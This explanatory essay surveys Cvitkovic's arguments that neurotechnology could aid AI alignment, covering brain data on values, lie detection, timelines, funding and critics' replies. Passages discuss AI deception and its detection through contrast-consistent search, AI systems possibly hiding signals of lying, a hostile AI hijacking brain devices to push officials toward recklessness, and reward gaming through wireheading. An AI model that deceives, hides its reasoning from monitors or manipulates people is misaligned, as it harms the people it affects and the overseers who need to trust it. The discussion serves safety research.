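Cvitkovic's first suggestion was to collect better data on human values. In Lisbon, he argued that moral judgments come from the brain, whatever one's theory of ethics, and that people had not described them well enough to align AI, despite thousands of years of using introspection and language. Developers usually rely on judgments that people express consciously, in words or votes. Brain imaging might also detect intuitions and doubts that people never express. A person could wear a scanner and smart glasses, which would record the situation that prompted each reaction.

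He proposed a forecasting question that would test this idea well: when will a brain-imaging system predict a person's answer to a yes-or-no moral question with more than 90% accuracy?

Imaging might also measure wellbeing, which people remember and predict poorly. An AI system's goal could then include raising measured wellbeing. Cvitkovic warned that this could go badly wrong, because the system might raise the measurement without improving anyone's life, for instance by stimulating the brain's pleasure circuits directly (wireheading).

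Better data would not solve the whole problem, because an AI system may accurately predict what people would approve of and still pursue something else. In *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, a forum discussion of similar proposals, one respondent objected that giving an unaligned system access to people's neural states would itself be dangerous.

Another route is to copy all or part of the brain, which Cvitkovic called perhaps the closest thing we have to an optimiser aligned with human values. A complete simulation of someone's brain would share at least that person's values. A partial copy might reproduce the brain's way of learning, or only its safer functions. For example, if exploration and self-preservation use separate circuits, designers could copy only the circuits for exploration. Researchers could also ask a brain-like AI and a person the same moral question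 and compare their internal computations. This would require what Cvitkovic called "human interpretability", an understanding of how the person's brain reached its answer.

Human values may also belong to groups rather than individuals. Cvitkovic therefore suggested training models on brain data to reproduce many people's moral judgments. An advanced AI system could consult these models as a "moral parliament", since real people would answer too slowly. The models' errors in predicting each person's judgments would have to be much smaller than the differences between people's judgments. Otherwise the parliament's disagreements would mostly reflect those errors.

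Finally, neurotechnology might help people reason and cooperate. Even if most developers build safe AI, a single developer that doesn't could cause a disaster. With accurate lie detection, companies that control advanced AI hardware could sell only to customers who proved they didn't intend to build certain risky systems. Cvitkovic wrote that such schemes need not involve coercion. But a buyer with no other supplier would have little choice, and a sincere buyer could later change plans. In Lisbon, he said the uses he opposed included perfect lie detectors in the hands of authoritarian governments.

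### Two risks

Neurotechnology could give AI systems a new way to influence people. Cvitkovic imagined a device that helps government officials control their impulses. A hostile AI system could take over the device and make the officials more reckless or vengeful, which might escalate a conflict. Devices that only read the brain would avoid most of this danger, though they could still show an AI system whether its persuasion was working. He added that a system clever enough to exploit neurotechnology might not need it to cause a catastrophe.

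The other risk is that brain research could speed up AI progress. Deep learning drew some of its early ideas from models of neurons, and new discoveries might suggest more powerful algorithms. Cvitkovic hoped they would help aligned systems more than dangerous ones, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident of this in advance.

This second risk may be small. In slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a researcher with experience of the MICrONS brain-mapping project argues that AI has largely separated from neuroscience, and that building intelligence mostly takes data and computing power, not a deep understanding of intelligence. The argument concerns expensive experiments, because ideas from neuroscience are cheap to test in software. If the argument is right, it also weakens Cvitkovic's hope that detailed brain research will shape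 the design of safe AI.

The question remains open. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, by Bain, McCay and Singh for a July 2026 forum in Sydney, considers the hypothesis that advanced neurotechnology will supply more brain data and lead to better brain models, which AI researchers could then use.

### Estimates of time and money

Cvitkovic estimated that neurotechnologies then in clinical trials could have large-scale effects in one to five decades, with a mean of 30 years. He based this on the histories of neurotechnologies and other inventions, including these:

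| Technology | Period measured | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-brain stimulation | First human implants to regular use | 40 years, including a 20-year regulatory pause |
| Cochlear implants | First human implant to regular use | 50 years |
| Prozac | Synthesis to approval, with wide use soon after | 15 years |
| Mobile phones | Prototype to near-universal use | 30 years |
| Laser eye surgery | Conception to standard procedure | 12 years |
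| Electrode arrays in the cortex | First human use in 2004 | No approved commercial BCI by 2022 |

He started from a general rule of thumb of 20 years between an invention's first demonstration and its adoption. The histories made this look too short, so he chose 30 years, plus or minus 20, by judgment rather than calculation. He acknowledged that the cases didn't share one definition of adoption. They also leave out most inventions that never reached the public, so the estimate may be too optimistic for any particular device.

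His estimate for AI safety was shorter. He thought that, with concerted effort, neurotechnologies already in clinical or preclinical development could become useful in 10 to 20 years. In his examples, neurotechnologies tended to take that long to get from preclinical work to a successful demonstration in humans, and he argued that an imaging device could help AI safety without widespread adoption. His leading candidate was ultrasound imaging, because prototypes had ten times better spatial resolution, temporal resolution and sensitivity than functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. But showing that a scanner works in humans wouldn't show that it could read moral judgments, so his estimate leaves little time for the neuroscience that would have to follow.

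Cvitkovic also estimated that the world spends at least $20 billion a year on neuroscience, and about $4 billion on neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs. He put government and non-profit funding for neurotechnology at about $2 billion, including roughly $400 million from the US government's BRAIN Initiative, $300 million from non-profits, and an uncertain amount from China. For private investment, he used an outside estimate of $850 million in the last quarter of 2021, but was unsure of its quality. Four such quarters would bring the total to $5.4 billion, so his $4 billion estimate was cautious. He said it could be wrong by 50% in either direction.

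Almost none of this money had differential development as its stated purpose. Cvitkovic thought a new donor could start with less than $100,000 by funding forecasting research or a pool of shared patents. He also knew of three teams ready to start FROs, each of which would need tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

### Does a device need many users?

Several forum readers doubted that the technology could do what Cvitkovic hoped. One argued that existing scanners and brain stimulators had little relevance to catastrophic risks, and that computational research would achieve more. Cvitkovic agreed about the existing devices, which he had not recommended funding. But he replied that computational neuroscience depends on measuring and manipulating the brain well, which requires better tools.

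Another reader had left the BCI field after concluding that it was stuck. Tissue around the brain filters the signals that reach external sensors, and scar tissue forms around implanted electrodes. Drugs can reduce the scarring, but few healthy people would take them or have surgery for a recreational device. In reply, Cvitkovic pointed to ultrasound, electrodes delivered through blood vessels, and cell therapies that make neurons respond to light. He accepted that non-medical BCIs would spread slowly, but wrote that "they don't need a fast adoption curve to be relevant to AI safety".

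This reply works for some of his proposals. Researchers could use a few volunteers to study how the brain learns, and a system that learned its values from one person might behave very differently if it had better access to that person's judgments. Lie detection could be useful even if only the buyers of advanced hardware took part. But improving a whole society's reasoning would require many users.

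### The 2023 essay

"Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment" sets out Cvitkovic's case in numbered propositions, each with supporting reasons. He published it on his own website and linked to it from LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, because his site had no comments section. The title is stronger than his earlier claims. In Lisbon he had called neurotechnology "not a silver bullet" and only one part of a broader portfolio.

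According to a LessWrong comment by Joseph Emerson, the essay's second reason for its first proposition is that researchers must define a mental operation known from humans, such as deception, before they can find out whether an AI system performs it. The best way to check their definition, on this argument, is to test it in people.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain*, a research proposal that Cvitkovic helped develop and that credits him with many of its ideas, makes the same argument. Lying involves saying something one doesn't believe, so observers can't identify a lie from behaviour alone. They also need to know what belief is and how to detect it inside the system. The proposal adds that researchers should try interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what happens inside an AI system, on humans before relying on them to align a very capable AI. It doesn't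 specify which ideas are Cvitkovic's, so this second argument may not appear in his essay in the same form.

The proposal would test a method called contrast-consistent search. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity as it processed pairs of opposite statements, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals". The classifier often identified which statements were true, even when the model's own answers were wrong. But this doesn't prove that the model believes anything, because the information may not affect what the model does.

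The proposed experiment would apply the method to people in a powerful fMRI scanner. Unlike a language model, a trustworthy volunteer can report what they believe, so researchers could compare the scan with the volunteer's report. They could then ask the volunteer to lie. If people can hide the signal by lying or by thinking of something else, advanced AI systems might be able to do something similar. However, the method finds only beliefs that can be put into words.

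These arguments go further than the 2022 report, in which Cvitkovic suggested comparing human brains with AI systems built to imitate them. The newer arguments apply to any AI system that people describe in human terms, including language models that work quite differently from brains.

One of the two main objections to the essay on LessWrong came from a commenter who had once hoped that neuroscience would reveal the values a friendly AI should have. The commenter argued that this would take theories as well as tools and data. Cvitkovic apparently replied, "Agree!" This is a significant concession, since he had argued in Lisbon that tools were the field's main bottleneck.

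Emerson made the other objection, though he said he wasn't yet sure how convincing it was. Researchers could define deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. They could then find and remove whatever internal process produces that behaviour, without deciding whether it resembles human lying. In his example, a language model answers a question correctly in one setting and falsely in another. It might be lying, or playing a character who gives false answers. A definition based on human lying could miss the second case, though both are harmful.

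The research proposal offers a partial answer. Looking only at a model's outputs is risky because people can mislead others with carefully chosen true statements, and humans may struggle to check what more capable systems tell them. But Emerson's approach also examines the model's internal workings, so tests in humans could be a useful check on interpretability methods without being critical to alignment.

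### Will it arrive in time?

Cvitkovic's timeline of 10 to 20 years, counted from 2022, ends between 2032 and 2042. Some forecasters expect AI systems to surpass human experts well before then. If that happens, neurotechnology developed on that timeline will come too late to influence how people build the first such systems. Capable AI might speed up the work, but surgery, human trials and regulatory approval would still take time.

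Cvitkovic recognised part of this problem. According to Protocol Labs' transcript, he said in Lisbon that none of his proposals was likely to matter within five years and that work on language-model safety, interpretability and governance should not shrink to make room for them.

Other supporters of neurotechnology shared the concern. In *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, lisathiergart and Forest Neurotech chief executive Norman (2023) summarised a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers and specialists. The participants sorted their ideas into six categories, including whole-brain simulation, human enhancement and the use of brain signals to reward an AI system for good behaviour, then ranked the categories by development time, feasibility and likely effect on alignment. The approaches with the greatest potential effect were generally the least feasible and the slowest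 to develop. The rankings are only rough expert judgments, since separate small groups ranked each factor, but they suggest that the timing problem is worst for the most ambitious ideas.

Norman nevertheless defended the work in a later comment. He accepted that the next generation of BCIs might come too late, but thought they were probably worth developing for alignment because developing them mostly requires different funding and expertise from other safety research. Cvitkovic had made a similar argument about expertise in 2022. The argument is weaker for an organisation that could do either kind of work.

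In 2022, Cvitkovic listed AE Studio, a software company, among organisations with neurotechnology projects worth funding. In December 2023, Berg announced in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* that the company was moving effort from brain-computer interfaces to technical alignment research because it now expected advanced AI sooner.

### Neuroscience for AI safety since the essay

Other researchers have continued to look to the brain for ideas about safe AI, especially computations that designers could copy. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recommends studying particular human abilities rather than copying the whole brain, since not everything about humans is safe. For example, people are hard to fool with the small changes to an image that can mislead an AI system, and they can balance competing rewards and imagine what others are thinking. Scientists understand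 these abilities poorly, and the essay argues that large-scale brain recording could help explain them. This supports Cvitkovic's view that better tools matter, though it doesn't solve the timing problem.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* is about how the brain acquires its goals. It distinguishes the brain's learning system from its steering system, which supplies the reward signals that guide learning. Human and squirrel learning systems have largely the same structure, but their steering systems reward different things, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn complicated social skills. An engineer who understood the human reward signals might be able to give an AI system similar social motives. Human social skills include deception, however, so the engineer would have to choose carefully what to copy.

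*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* announces a revised series on the related problem of designing a reward function for an AI system that learns as the brain does. The series treats such systems as a future technology and argues that today's language models are not artificial general intelligence. Neuroscience has more time to contribute if the most dangerous systems will be brain-like and are still some way off, but knowledge of the brain's reward signals may be less useful if those systems develop from current language models.

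Much of neurotechnology is still directed at medicine. In January 2026, *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* described "some progress" in designing brain–machine interfaces to restore vision, along with advances in understanding and treating addiction and neurodegenerative disease. Such work may eventually produce the instruments Cvitkovic wants, but a device can restore sight without being able to identify a belief or a moral judgment.
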